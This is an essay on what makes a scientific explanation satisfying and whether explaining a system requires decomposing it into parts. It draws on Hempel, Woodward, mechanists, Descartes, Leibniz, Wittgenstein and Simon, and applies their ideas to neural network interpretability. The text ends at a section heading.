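# What counts as a satisfying explanation, and whether explaining a system means taking it apart

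## What explanations and learned systems are

Decomposition means dividing a system into parts, or its activity into sub-operations, in order to explain what the whole does. According to an old ideal, a person understands a complex thing by dividing it into separate parts, each clear by itself, and then considering them together. Descartes included a version of this ideal in his rules of method in the seventeenth century. Anatomists and biochemists have worked by something like it, and in the last decade researchers have applied it to neural networks, the learned programs behind today's AI systems. Philosophers of science disagree about how much of explanation the ideal covers, which matters in practice to anyone who has to explain a system that can't be divided into such parts.

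A human heart has two upper chambers, which receive blood, and two lower ones, which expel it, with four valves that each let blood through in one direction. When a lower chamber contracts, the pressure shuts the valve behind the blood and opens the valve ahead of it, so the blood can only go forward. Most people would accept this as an explanation of how the heart pumps. It is less clear that the division into chambers and valves is what makes it an explanation. A labelled drawing shows the same division, but a reader who didn't know what the valves do couldn't learn from it how the heart pumps. The explanation also has to include what each part does, in what order, and which way the parts face, because a heart with one valve sewn in backwards would have the same parts but wouldn't pump properly.

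Some of the explanation comes from outside the heart. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, observe that describing the heart's function as pumping places it within a larger circulatory system that delivers oxygen and nutrients to the body. Some questions about the heart can also be answered without describing its parts. A heart that expels 70 millilitres per beat at 70 beats a minute pumps about 4.9 litres a minute. If the rate drops to 50 and the volume per beat stays the same, the output falls to 3.5 litres a minute, because output is the volume per beat multiplied by the rate.

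### Explanation and understanding

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, introduced two terms that philosophers still use. The explanandum is the sentence that describes the phenomenon to be explained, and the explanans is the set of sentences that account for it. The choice of explanandum comes first and constrains the explanans. "How do hearts pump?" and "Why did this heart stop last night?" need different answers, even though both concern the same organ. An account can also be true and detailed without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which describes a species accurately but doesn't explain how it came to look or behave that way.

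Understanding is something a person has or lacks. An explanation of how the sun bends starlight, written in the field equations of general relativity, may enlighten a physicist and mean nothing to a layperson, though it is equally correct for both. Someone can also memorize and recite a correct explanation without understanding any of it. According to *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* (2022), virtually all philosophers accept this and attribute the failure to a missing ability to reason. They disagree about which ability is missing. Some say it is the ability to construct explanatory models and others the ability to evaluate them, but the most prominent candidate is the ability to work out what would have happened if things had been different. The feeling of understanding is distinct from the ability and can occur without it.

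### Four accounts of explanation

Hempel and Oppenheim held that to explain an event is to derive it from laws. They required the explanans (the statements offered as the explanation) to logically entail a description of the event, to contain general laws that the derivation needs, to be testable, and to be true. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, whose column drops briefly before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and gives the mercury more room. Then the mercury warms and expands considerably more than the glass. The laws of thermal expansion and the poor conductivity of glass, together with the facts about this tube and this water, entail the drop and the rise that follows. The same derivation, done beforehand, would have been a prediction, and Hempel and Oppenheim thought an explanation incomplete unless it could have served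 as one.

None of the four conditions requires an explanation to describe a system's parts, though the thermometer example does mention glass and mercury. For example, we can derive where Mars will be next year from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and Mars's present position and velocity. This derivation treats Mars as a single mass and uses no facts about its internal structure.

The standard objection to this account concerns a flagpole. A pole of height *h*, with the sun at an angle *θ* above the horizon, casts a shadow of length *s* = *h* / tan *θ*, and deriving the shadow's length this way seems to explain it. But one can also derive the pole's height from the shadow, as *h* = *s* tan *θ*. This derivation meets the account's conditions just as well, yet hardly anyone thinks the shadow explains the height. A related objection is that a derivation can rely on something irrelevant.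 From the true generalization that men who take birth control pills do not become pregnant, one can derive that a particular man on the pill will not, though the pills have nothing to do with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual diagnosis is that a derivation can succeed without naming a cause. A derivation from a full inventory of a system's parts could have the same fault, because one could calculate what the system will do from all its parts without learning which of them mattered.

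In a 1989 essay on explanatory unification, Philip Kitcher kept the idea that explanations are derivations but denied that anyone can judge them one at a time. On his account, a derivation explains if it belongs to the set that best unifies what scientists accept, and the best set yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns of argument. One such pattern can be drawn from the claim that people with two copies of the sickle-cell variant of a gene develop sickle-cell anaemia. Replacing the variant and the disease with blanks, and adding instructions about what may fill them, produces a template that works for many inherited traits.

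Kitcher's discussion of the sex ratio shows why details about a system's parts may be irrelevant to an explanation. Suppose that over a century the hospitals of a city record about 1.04 boys born for every girl. The complete causal history of that figure includes vast numbers of facts about sperm, eggs and pregnancies, but Kitcher argues that nobody who asks about the ratio wants that history. The explanation is that natural selection pushes the species towards equal numbers of males and females at reproductive age, and since more males die before then, more must be born. This explanation would apply to any large human population. Kitcher left open whether the causal history is a worse explanation or not an explanation at all.

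He answers the flagpole case by saying that scientists already have a pattern for deriving the sizes of things from how they originated and what has happened to them since. Deriving sizes from shadows would add another pattern without yielding new conclusions. In 1992 the philosopher Eric Barnes replied with a case in which this defence seems to fail. Newtonian mechanics works equally well in both directions of time, so deriving the planets' present motions from their future ones unifies exactly as much as deriving them from past ones, yet we do not think the future explains the present. Unification may therefore improve an explanation without being what makes it an explanation.

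The account associated with James Woodward starts from causes. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) proposed that an explanation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, which are questions about interventions. In the strict sense used here, an intervention on a variable *X* changes *X* in a way that can affect the outcome *Y* only through *X*. This deals with the flagpole case, because sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow, for instance with a second lamp, doesn't change the pole.

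A drug trial approximates an intervention of this kind. Because patients are assigned to groups at random, a difference in recovery between the groups is good evidence that the drug caused it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) points out, the trial can establish that the drug causes recovery without showing how it acts in the body. Parts are therefore optional on this account too. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, notes that psychological or social variables can satisfy the interventionist condition as well as fine-grained physical ones can. She also asks whether the account can ever show that a high-level explanation is better, and its early formulations seem unable to. They offer little help in choosing between explanations with parts and explanations without them.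 A pharmacologist who finds the receptor that the drug binds to can answer further questions, such as what would happen in a patient who lacks the receptor, but whether those answers are worth the work depends on who is asking.

Machamer, Darden and Craver, by contrast, include parts in their definition of mechanisms, which are "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. They hold that describing a phenomenon's mechanism explains it. Their example is the electrical signal in a nerve cell. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. When a spreading electrical change arrives, it repels positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped section of a protein in the cell membrane. That section rotates and opens a pore. Another section of the protein folds into the pore and makes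 it selective for sodium, and sodium ions flow in until the inside is positive, peaking at roughly 50 millivolts. Each stage produces the next, so the explanation would have a gap if a biologist could not say what activity leads from one stage to another.

Explaining a system by smaller and smaller parts has to stop somewhere, and Machamer and colleagues let each field decide where. Molecular biologists stop at molecules and ions and rarely go down to quantum mechanics, because they don't need it to answer their questions. Mechanists disagree about how much detail a good explanation needs above that level. Craver has called the classic Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve signal a sketch of a mechanism, since it gave a role to the opening and closing of channels but did not specify the molecules responsible. Critics answer that leaving detail out can improve an explanation.

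Of the four accounts, only the mechanists' requires an explanation to describe parts. The mechanists limited their claims to molecular biology and neurobiology, and said they did not think all explanations describe mechanisms. A system with no separable parts would have no mechanism in their sense, but a law, a unifying pattern or a set of answers about interventions could still explain it.

### Three levels of description

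A question about how a system works can also be ambiguous in a way that none of these accounts resolves. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr used a cash register to distinguish three levels for describing anything that processes information.

The top level concerns what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds, which is the right operation because shoppers and shopkeepers expect the total to be the same whatever order the goods are rung up in, and whether they are paid for together or in two piles. Someone can understand this important fact about the machine without opening it. The middle level concerns the procedure. The register might represent prices in decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry, or it might work in binary. The bottom level concerns the material that carries out the procedure, such as toothed wheels in an old register and transistors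 in a new one. A child who adds on paper from right to left may be following the same procedure as a supermarket till, in very different material.

At the two lower levels, decomposing a system means either dividing its procedure into sub-operations, such as "add a column" and "carry", or dividing its material into pieces. Localization is the further claim that a particular piece performs a particular operation. This claim can be true of one machine and false of another that follows the same procedure. For example, a particular lever may do the carrying in a mechanical register, while in an electronic one the same transistors may take part in carrying and in many other operations.

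### What a neural network is

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers that no person chose. Its smallest working unit, the neuron, does simple arithmetic. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number of its own, adds the results and usually makes some small adjustment, such as replacing a negative total with zero. For two incoming numbers *x*₁ and *x*₂ the output is

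max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*).

The multipliers *w*₁ and *w*₂ are weights, and *b* is a fixed offset. The network's parameters are all such numbers. With weights of 0.5 and −1 and no offset, the inputs 4 and 1 give an output of 1, and the inputs 3 and 2 give −0.5, which becomes 0. After training, the weights normally stay the same whatever the input. The numbers the network computes along the way, called activations, change with every input.

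Neurons in a neural network are arranged in layers, and each layer processes the output of earlier ones. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI) (Rabiza, 2024) describes this sequence in an image classifier. Lower layers detect edges, lines and curves, higher layers respond to more complex and abstract shapes, and the last stage turns the resulting numbers into a probability for each possible label.

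A language model is a network that predicts text. It splits a passage into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers that successive layers revise. Most current language models also contain attention heads, which move information from one token to another. For each token, a head computes how much to draw from each earlier token, then adds in their information in those proportions. After "the keys that Anna lost", for example, the choice between "is" and "are" depends on "keys" being plural, and a head might carry that information to the end of the phrase. The final layer gives a probability for every token that could come next.

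Training sets the weights, which start out as random numbers. The training program takes a passage, has the network predict each next token and measures how far off the predictions were. It then calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, makes all those changes together and repeats the process with more text. Nobody writes a rule for plurals. If the finished network handles plurals well, that is because an arrangement of weights that does so reduced the error. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with 29 authors, that developers "only need to design the training process". In almost all cases, developers do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

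This ignorance is odd because the developers can read every weight and record every activation. With enough time, they could work out the output for any input exactly by doing the arithmetic themselves, but the derivation would take billions of steps and wouldn't show which ones mattered. In Marr's terms, they know the bottom level completely and have a fair idea of the top one, since they chose the task, but they don't know the procedure in between.

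Good performance does not show what procedure a system uses, either. Sharkey and colleagues cite image networks that recognize elephants more by skin texture than by shape, and others that identify a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it. A person and such a network might agree on every photograph of a fish in an angler's hands but disagree about a fish in the sea, where there are no fingers to detect.

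### Ablation and mechanistic interpretability

Researchers can intervene on a network far more easily than a physiologist can intervene on a living heart. One basic intervention is ablation, which means removing or silencing a part to see what changes. In an animal, this involves destroying or numbing tissue. In a network, the researcher replaces the output of a neuron or an attention head with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the model then makes mistakes choosing between "is" and "are" but otherwise writes as before, the silenced part made a difference to that choice. This answers one what-if question in Woodward's sense, but it does not show what the part was doing. A car stops whether a mechanic cuts the fuel line or takes out the pistons, so she could not tell from the stopping alone which part carries fuel and which turns combustion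 into motion.

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a trained network by the computations inside it. Sharkey and colleagues contrast it with earlier work on why a model made a particular decision, since it aims to explain how the model solves a whole class of problems. In one approach they describe, a researcher starts with a concept, such as plurality, and looks for components that correspond to it. In the other, the researcher reverse engineers the network by breaking it into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing those hypotheses. Layers, heads and neurons are the obvious parts to start with because the designers put them there, but each may not have a distinct function after training.

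Rabiza connects this work to the philosophers' mechanisms. In his view, researchers who explain a network rely on decomposition, localization and recomposition. Recomposition means showing that the parts and their organization together produce the behaviour of the whole. He presents this stage as optional, but the backwards valve suggests that it should be required, since a pump can fail to work even when the list of its parts and their jobs is correct.

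In their review, Sharkey and colleagues also count a network's decision-making as understood when researchers can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as more precise control. The method begins by taking the network apart, as a mechanist would, but it is judged by prediction and control, which are closer to what Hempel and Woodward asked of an explanation. A method that predicted and controlled a network equally well without finding its parts would also meet that standard, though it would no longer be mechanistic interpretability.

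## What clarity requires: separate parts, or connections in view

Researchers who begin by breaking a network into simpler parts are following advice that René Descartes gave about four centuries ago. His fullest account of it is *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, an unfinished treatise probably written in the 1620s. In 1637 he published a much shorter version in the *Discourse on Method*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Method* (2020) treats the four rules in the *Discourse* as a summary of the longer work. The first is to accept only what the mind perceives so clearly and distinctly that there is no reason to doubt it. The second is to divide each difficulty into as many parts as possible, and as many as its solution requires. The third is to start with the simplest things and move step by step to the most complex. The fourth is to make lists and reviews complete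 enough to be sure that nothing is left out.

### Simple natures

For Descartes, the simplest parts are notions rather than physical components. In the *Rules* he called them simple natures, notions that the mind cannot divide into others that it knows more distinctly. Shape, extension and motion belong to bodies, doubt and volition belong to minds, and existence and duration belong to both. Descartes pointed out that a body with a shape is one thing, since its shape and its extension never existed apart. It is a compound only for our understanding, because we have to grasp each notion separately before we can judge that both apply to the same body. His method therefore divides problems and ideas, and concluding that things themselves divide in the same way requires a further assumption.

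For Descartes, we know simple natures by intuition, a grasp so easy and distinct that it leaves no room for doubt. For example, anyone can intuit that a triangle has just three sides. Deduction extends this knowledge by moving from one proposition to another, and at each step we intuit that the next one follows.

Whether a problem can be divided depends on its structure, and a bigger problem may divide more easily than a smaller one. Descartes's *Philosophical Essays and Correspondence* gives the example of finding three numbers between 3 and 48 such that each number in the series is the same multiple of the one before. The middle number is the square root of 3 × 48, which is 12. The same operation on 3 and 12 gives 6, and on 12 and 48 it gives 24. Finding two such numbers between 3 and 24 involves fewer unknowns, but there is no middle number to find first, so one has to work out 6 and 12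 together.

### The lens that focuses parallel rays

Descartes's most detailed illustration of the method is the problem of finding what curve a piece of glass must have to bend parallel rays of light so that they all meet at one point.

A mathematician working alone can work out only that the curve depends on how the angle at which a ray strikes the glass is related to the angle at which it continues inside. That relation belongs to physics, so he has to stop there. Guessing the relation would not help, because the curve he derived from it might not be the one that focuses light.

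Someone who also studies physics can continue. The relation between the angles depends on how they change from one transparent material to another. That change depends on how a ray penetrates a material, which depends on what light is. Knowing what light is requires knowing what a natural power is in general, which Descartes thought the mind could grasp by intuition. The inquirer then returns through the same questions in reverse order, answering each from the one before. If the nature of light is still not evident when he reaches it, he goes through the other natural powers and uses one of them as an analogy.

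The *Rules* contain this plan but no solution. Descartes gave one in his *Optics* of 1637, of which Superphysics carries an English version. The curve is an ellipse, and its proportions come from the law of refraction,

sin *i* = *n* sin *r*.

Here *i* and *r* are the ray's angles from the perpendicular to the surface, outside and inside the glass, and *n* is a number that depends on the glass, about 1.5 for common kinds. The length of the ellipse must be *n* times the distance between its foci, the two points whose distances to any point on the curve add up to the same total. If the ellipse is 15 centimetres long, for example, its foci are 10 centimetres apart. A ray that travels parallel to the long axis and 3.35 centimetres above it meets the glass at 45.2 degrees from the perpendicular, an angle whose sine is 0.709. Dividing by 1.5 gives 0.473, the sine of 28.2 degrees, and a ray that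 continues at that angle passes through the farther focus. The same calculation works for other rays parallel to the axis.

Descartes defended the law itself by comparing light to a tennis ball that breaks through a thin sheet and loses half its speed. He argued that the sheet opposes only the downward part of the ball's motion, so the sideways part stays the same. The slower ball needs twice as long to cover a given distance and drifts twice as far sideways in that time. The sine of its angle therefore doubles, whatever the initial angle.

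The comparison has serious faults. It uses a change in a ball's speed to explain the path of light, which Descartes believed arrives instantly. To bend the way light does on entering water, a ball would have to speed up, but in the nineteenth century Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Schuster (2000) writes in *Descartes Opticien* that Descartes's contemporaries tended not to find the model convincing, and that later readers asked how he had really obtained the law.

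Yet the ellipse is correct. Christiaan Huygens, who thought of light as a wave, arrived at the same curve in *On the Figures of the Transparent Bodies*. Descartes tells the lens-maker to find the proportion for the glass by experience. With that number and the law, the lens-maker can shape the lens without any opinion about natural powers. The answers to the first two questions in Descartes's series explain why the lens focuses light, and that explanation would hold whatever the answers to almost all the rest. This counts against the idea that an explanation is insecure until someone has traced it back to the simplest things.

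### Keeping a long chain in view

Even if every step is clear, a person may not see how the steps fit together. In Rule 7, Descartes considered someone who has worked out how A is related to B, B to C, C to D, and D to E. That person doesn't yet see how A is related to E, and can't without remembering all four relations. Descartes's remedy was to run through the relations repeatedly, faster each time, until he hardly relied on memory and "seemed to intuit the whole thing at once".

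This may work for four relations, but at one second each, a series of 5,000 takes well over an hour, and by the end nobody still has the beginning in mind. Descartes acknowledged this limit by comparing a deduction to a long chain whose links we can't all distinguish at a glance. He said that if we have seen each link joined to the next, we may say that we have seen how the last is connected to the first. But this falls short of what he was aiming at, because it depends on memory. Such a chain is not surveyable, where "surveyable" means small and ordered enough for one person to follow every step and keep the whole in view.

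Descartes makes the problem worse in Rule 9, where he recommends attending for a long time to the smallest and simplest things, because a person who looks at many objects at once sees none of them distinctly. If he is right, concentrating on each step to make it clear makes it harder to see all the steps together.

### Leibniz's grades of knowledge

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz separated these achievements more carefully in *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684). In the traditional translation, a person's knowledge of a thing is clear if it lets him recognize the thing. Most of us have clear knowledge of red, though we could not explain red to a blind man. Knowledge is distinct if the person can also list the marks by which he recognizes the thing, as an assayer can list the weight, colour and chemical tests that identify gold. It is adequate if he also knows each of those marks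 distinctly, and the marks of those marks, until nothing remains to analyse. Leibniz was not sure that humans have any perfectly adequate knowledge, though he thought our knowledge of numbers came close.

Leibniz also distinguished kinds of knowledge by how much someone has in mind at one time. In his example, a geometer reasoning about a chiliagon, a polygon with a thousand equal sides, doesn't think through what a side is, or equality, or a thousand. He uses the words in place of the thoughts and trusts that he could explain the words if he had to. Leibniz called this blind or symbolic thinking, and said that it occurs in algebra, arithmetic and almost everywhere else. He called knowledge intuitive to the extent that we can hold all the components of a notion in mind at once. Perfect knowledge, for him, would be both adequate and intuitive.

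Symbolic thinking is powerful because it can proceed without a view of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Early Modern Conceptions of Analysis* illustrates this with Leibniz's proof that 4 = 2 + 2. By definition 4 is 3 + 1, and 3 is 2 + 1, so 4 is (2 + 1) + 1. Regrouping gives 2 + (1 + 1), and since 2 is defined as 1 + 1, the result is 2 + 2. Anyone can check each substitution without picturing four objects, and the proof is equally good whether or not the person checking it feels enlightened.

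A complex notion may contain a contradiction that we don't notice. For instance, the phrase "the fastest motion" seems understandable but describes something impossible. If a wheel turned with the fastest motion and one of its spokes extended beyond the rim, the end of the spoke would move faster than the rim. Leibniz similarly complained that Descartes's first rule is useless without criteria for what is clear and distinct, because careless people often take obscure and confused ideas to be both. His own criteria were that the notions be possible and that the argument follow a form others can check. This seems an improvement, since other people can inspect a proof but not an intuition.

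### Kelvin's models and Duhem's objection

Two centuries later, the physicist Lord Kelvin proposed a more concrete test of understanding. "I never satisfy myself until I can make a mechanical model of a thing," he told an audience in Baltimore in 1884. The whole model had to be mechanical. Kelvin firmly believed that light was electromagnetic, but he couldn't build such a model of electromagnetism, so he concluded that he didn't understand it.

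The French physicist Pierre Duhem quoted these remarks in 1893 as an example of confusing a model with a theory. He wrote that a French or German physicist studying two electrified bodies would imagine a charged point in the space around them and give formulas for the force on it at each place. British physicists preferred Michael Faraday's picture, in which stretched elastic threads join the bodies and pull them together as they shorten. Duhem complained that one British book on electricity contained nothing but ropes running over pulleys, tubes pumping water and interlocking cogwheels. French readers often found the machinery harder to understand than the theory it was supposed to illustrate.

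Part of Duhem's case rests on a comparison of national minds, with Dickens's novels among the evidence, and deserves little weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* describes a better argument he made. Some British physicists were content to build two or more incompatible models of the same law. If these models all imitate the phenomenon, being able to build one does not show that its builder knows how nature produces the phenomenon. Descartes had conceded this point, remarking that a craftsman could make two clocks that look alike and keep equally good time but have entirely different wheels inside. A model can therefore be clear in every part without being faithful, that is, without matching how the system produces its behaviour.

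Kelvin's test is still a useful exercise, because someone who tries to build a working model soon discovers which steps he can't account for. But it was too strict as a requirement for all understanding. Physicists eventually stopped looking for wheels and springs behind electromagnetism and kept using Maxwell's equations, which explain a great deal without them. Duhem would have added that a physicist also needs rules that connect the letters in the equations to quantities he can measure.

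### Four kinds of analysis

Duhem's preferred theory of electricity relates charges, distances and forces without taking anything apart. Philosophers have called several such procedures analysis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analysis* distinguishes four conceptions of analysis.

Decompositional analysis breaks a thing into its components, and is what most people mean by "analysis". Regressive analysis starts with what one wants to establish and works back to principles that imply it. A Greek geometer who wanted to prove Pythagoras's theorem would draw the triangle with a square on each side, add some lines, and find that the result depends on theorems about congruent triangles. Descartes's treatment of the lens is also mostly regressive, since it works back to the law of refraction, which is not a component of a lens. Interpretive analysis translates a problem into a more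 convenient form before solving it. Descartes did this in geometry when he turned figures into equations, and Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell did it when they rewrote ordinary statements in logical notation. Connective analysis relates a thing to the larger whole it belongs to, as Machamer and colleagues did when they placed the heart's pumping within the circulation of the blood.

According to the encyclopedia, most actual analyses combine these procedures, and connective analysis might be better described as elucidating something than as explaining it. But connective analysis seems able to explain things too. For example, someone could divide a door key into handle, blade and notches, and the blade into grains of brass, without finding out why one notch is two millimetres deep. The notch has that depth because one of the pins in the lock has a matching length.

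### Wittgenstein's broom

As a young man, Ludwig Wittgenstein held that every proposition has one complete analysis, which ends in simple elements, but he attacked that view in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In section 47 he asks what the simple parts of a chair are. They could be the pieces of wood, the molecules or the atoms, and he answers that the question makes no sense until someone specifies what kind of division they mean. A chessboard could be said to consist of 64 squares, or of two colours and a pattern. A length of two centimetres could consist of two single centimetres, or of three centimetres in one direction and one back.

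Descartes had allowed for some of this. He wrote that the same thing may be simple from one point of view and derivative from another, as a species is simpler than an individual but not than a genus. He still thought there were a few natures that every attentive mind would recognize as simple. Wittgenstein's examples make this hard to believe, though they don't show that all divisions are equally good. A carpenter repairing a chair has reason to divide it at the joints but not halfway along a leg.

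In section 60, Wittgenstein considered someone who says that his broom is in the corner. One could replace this with a longer statement, that the broomstick and the brush are in the corner and the stick is fixed to the brush. The speaker need not have thought about the stick or the brush at all, though the longer statement seems to bring out what he really meant. If he asked a friend to bring him the broomstick and the brush that is fitted to it, the friend would not understand this better than a request for the broom, and would wonder why he had put it so oddly. Wittgenstein added in section 63 that a person who has only the analysed form may also be missing something.

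Without its last clause, the longer statement would also be true of a broken broom whose stick and brush lie side by side in the corner. The list of parts therefore conveys less than the word "broom", and the clause about how they are joined is needed to supply the rest. Even with that clause, the friend learns nothing new about where to look.

The best defence of Descartes is that people have other reasons for mentioning parts. If the broom wobbles, the stick may have come loose from the brush. If it is too short for a tall person, a longer stick will help. No one could work out either while treating the broom as an undivided object. Descartes granted that someone can know a triangle without ever having thought about angles, lines or the number three, but he still held that these notions come first in the order of knowledge. Wittgenstein's argument concerns what a speaker means. It succeeds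 against the claim that an analysed sentence always gives the meaning more fully, but it does not apply to explanations of how things work. Even so, the person who mends the broom has to know about the joint as well as the two pieces.

Wittgenstein recommended an overview instead of analysis. In section 122, he writes that we fail to understand partly because we cannot survey how we use our words, and that a surveyable presentation produces the understanding that consists in "seeing connections". He therefore thought it important to find, or even invent, intermediate cases. Goethe had wanted to study colours in a similar way, by ordering them instead of dividing white light as Newton had.

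Someone puzzled that 3 and the square root of −1 are both numbers might look in vain for an ingredient they share. Setting out the cases between them is more useful. Whole numbers can't solve 2*x* = 1, so mathematicians added fractions. They added negative numbers to solve *x* + 1 = 0, irrational numbers to solve *x*² = 2, and finally a root for *x*² = −1. Each extension resembles the one before it, and the puzzle disappears once the person sees the whole series.

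However, Wittgenstein was writing about language, and arranging cases does not by itself show what causes what. A museum can arrange the forelimbs of a bat, a whale and a horse so that visitors easily see the likeness, but they still won't know which muscle lifts the bat's wing.

### Three separate demands

Explanation in the Cartesian model requires that the thing have parts, that each part be clear on its own, and that a person be able to hold the whole in view. Descartes hoped to meet all three requirements together, but an explanation can meet some without the others.

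An airliner's parts catalogue divides the aircraft into many thousands of numbered items, but a passenger could identify few of them, and no one could keep them in mind together. A shop's till roll divides the year's takings into sales that are each clear, but nobody can survey them all. Something can also be clear without having parts. Leibniz thought that we understand basic notions through themselves, because they have no components.

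A chess piece is not clear on its own. Someone who examines a knight by itself learns only that it looks like a horse. To understand its role in the game, he has to know how it moves, what it can capture and what the players are trying to do. The rules fit on a page or two, so a beginner can soon survey them, but he can't learn the pieces one at a time before learning the game.

It is even possible to have the whole in view with no parts at all. At ordinary pressures, a fixed quantity of gas very nearly obeys the law

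*pV* = *cT*,

where *p* is its pressure, *V* its volume, *T* its temperature measured from absolute zero, and *c* a constant. If someone halves the volume and keeps the temperature the same, the pressure doubles. A student can take in the whole relation at a glance, and pressure, volume and temperature are properties of the gas as a whole.

The second and third demands can also conflict. To multiply 47 by 36, a schoolchild may work out 40 × 30, 40 × 6, 7 × 30 and 7 × 6, and add the results to get 1,692. If the multiplications are too hard for her, she can start from zero and add 47 thirty-six times. If the additions are too hard, she can count to 1,692 in ones. Each method has simpler steps than the last but needs more of them, and when she counts in ones she can no longer see how the answer is related to 47 and 36.

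## Checking whether a system comes apart

A schoolchild can split 47 × 36 into four multiplications because the answer to each one doesn't affect the others. The parts of most systems do affect one another, so someone may be able to study them one at a time only if those effects are weak or slow enough to ignore for a while.

### Rooms in a building

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes near-decomposable systems, whose parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. Mechanists and their critics both still use this account. Simon's example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, though one room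 may still be much warmer than another. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

Over a few hours, each room therefore behaves almost as if the other rooms did not exist. Over days, the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures, so someone studying the building needs only one thermometer per room.

Simon thought such systems make up a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems but are common in nature. In chemistry, the covalent bonds that hold a molecule together typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for the hydrogen bonds that can link one molecule to another. In an economy, the price of a commodity depends mainly on the prices and quantities of a few others. He noted one exception: household consumption has strong links to most industries.

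### Two watchmakers

Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to explain why nature might favour this arrangement. Their watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten of the larger units. This takes 111 assemblies (100 + 10 + 1), but an interruption undoes only the one in progress.

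Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time Tempus or Hora adds a part. Tempus then finishes a watch in 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of his attempts, or about 44 in a million, while Hora finishes an assembly in 0.99¹⁰ of hers, or about nine out of ten. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. That seems to be about double the correct figure, because it leaves out most of the time Hora spends on the assemblies she completes. In a full calculation, Tempus adds a part about 2.3 million times per finished watch and Hora about 1,170 times. At one second per part, Tempus needs 27 days of continuous work and Hora needs 20 minutes.

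Simon concluded, without taking the numbers seriously as biology, that complex things evolve much faster if there are stable intermediate forms, so the complex things we find will tend to consist of units within units. This gives some reason to expect separable parts in an organism, but less reason to expect them in a neural network, because training adjusts all the weights together instead of assembling the network from units that already work.

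He also described a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief who can only test whole combinations needs about fifty billion billion tries on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 500. The faulty safe has the same dials, but he can find the correct setting for each one separately.

### Four temperatures

A small version of the building shows what the strengths of the links have to be. Take four objects in two pairs, with temperatures *T*₁ and *T*₂ in the first pair and *T*₃ and *T*₄ in the second. Heat flows between the members of a pair with coupling 1, and between members of different pairs with coupling 0.01. The first temperature then changes at the rate

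d*T*₁/d*t* = (*T*₂ − *T*₁) + 0.01(*T*₃ − *T*₁) + 0.01(*T*₄ − *T*₁),

and the other three follow equations of the same form.

Subtracting the equation for *T*₂ from the one for *T*₁ shows that the difference within the pair shrinks at a rate of 2.02. The direct exchange contributes 2, since heat leaves one object and enters the other, and the weak links contribute 0.02. When we average the two equations instead, the exchange inside the pair cancels out. What remains is that the difference between the two pairs' averages shrinks at a rate of 0.04. (A difference that shrinks at rate *r* is multiplied by e^(−*rt*) after a time *t*.)

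If time is measured in hours and the objects start at 30, 20, 14 and 6 degrees, then after two hours they are at 24.5, 24.3, 10.6 and 10.5. The two objects in each pair are now at almost the same temperature, while the gap between the pairs has barely changed. Someone who studied only the first pair would have predicted 25.1 and 24.9, each too high by only 0.6 of a degree. After 100 hours they would still predict 25 degrees, but the pair would be at 17.6. By then the averages of the two pairs are enough to describe the whole system.

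If every coupling is 1, each object approaches the overall average of 17.5 degrees at a rate of 4, and every difference between objects shrinks at the same rate. Nothing settles first, and grouping the first object with the second is no better than grouping it with the third. In an intermediate case, with a coupling of 0.5 between the pairs, the two rates are 2 and 3, so the pairs still exist but are hardly worth studying separately.

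Weak links can also add up. With 100 pairs instead of two, and the same coupling of 0.01 between members of different pairs, each object has 198 weak links. Differences between pairs then shrink at a rate of 2 and differences within them at 3.98, so a pair can no longer settle before the rest of the system affects it. In a network where each part has thousands of connections, two groups may therefore not be separate even if every connection between them is weak.

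Simon suspected that complex systems without this structure may "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", because following them would take more memory and calculation than we have. A system of 1,000 variables has 499,500 pairs of variables, and each pair could have its own coupling. If the variables fall into 100 groups of ten, we need only 4,500 couplings within the groups and 4,950 between the groups' averages. Simon left open whether we understand the world because it has this structure, or whether it seems to have it because we fail to notice the rest.

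But the four objects with equal couplings are very easy to understand even though they are not near-decomposable, because one rule covers them all. We fail to understand a system when its couplings are both strong everywhere and irregular.

### When a whole is the sum of its parts

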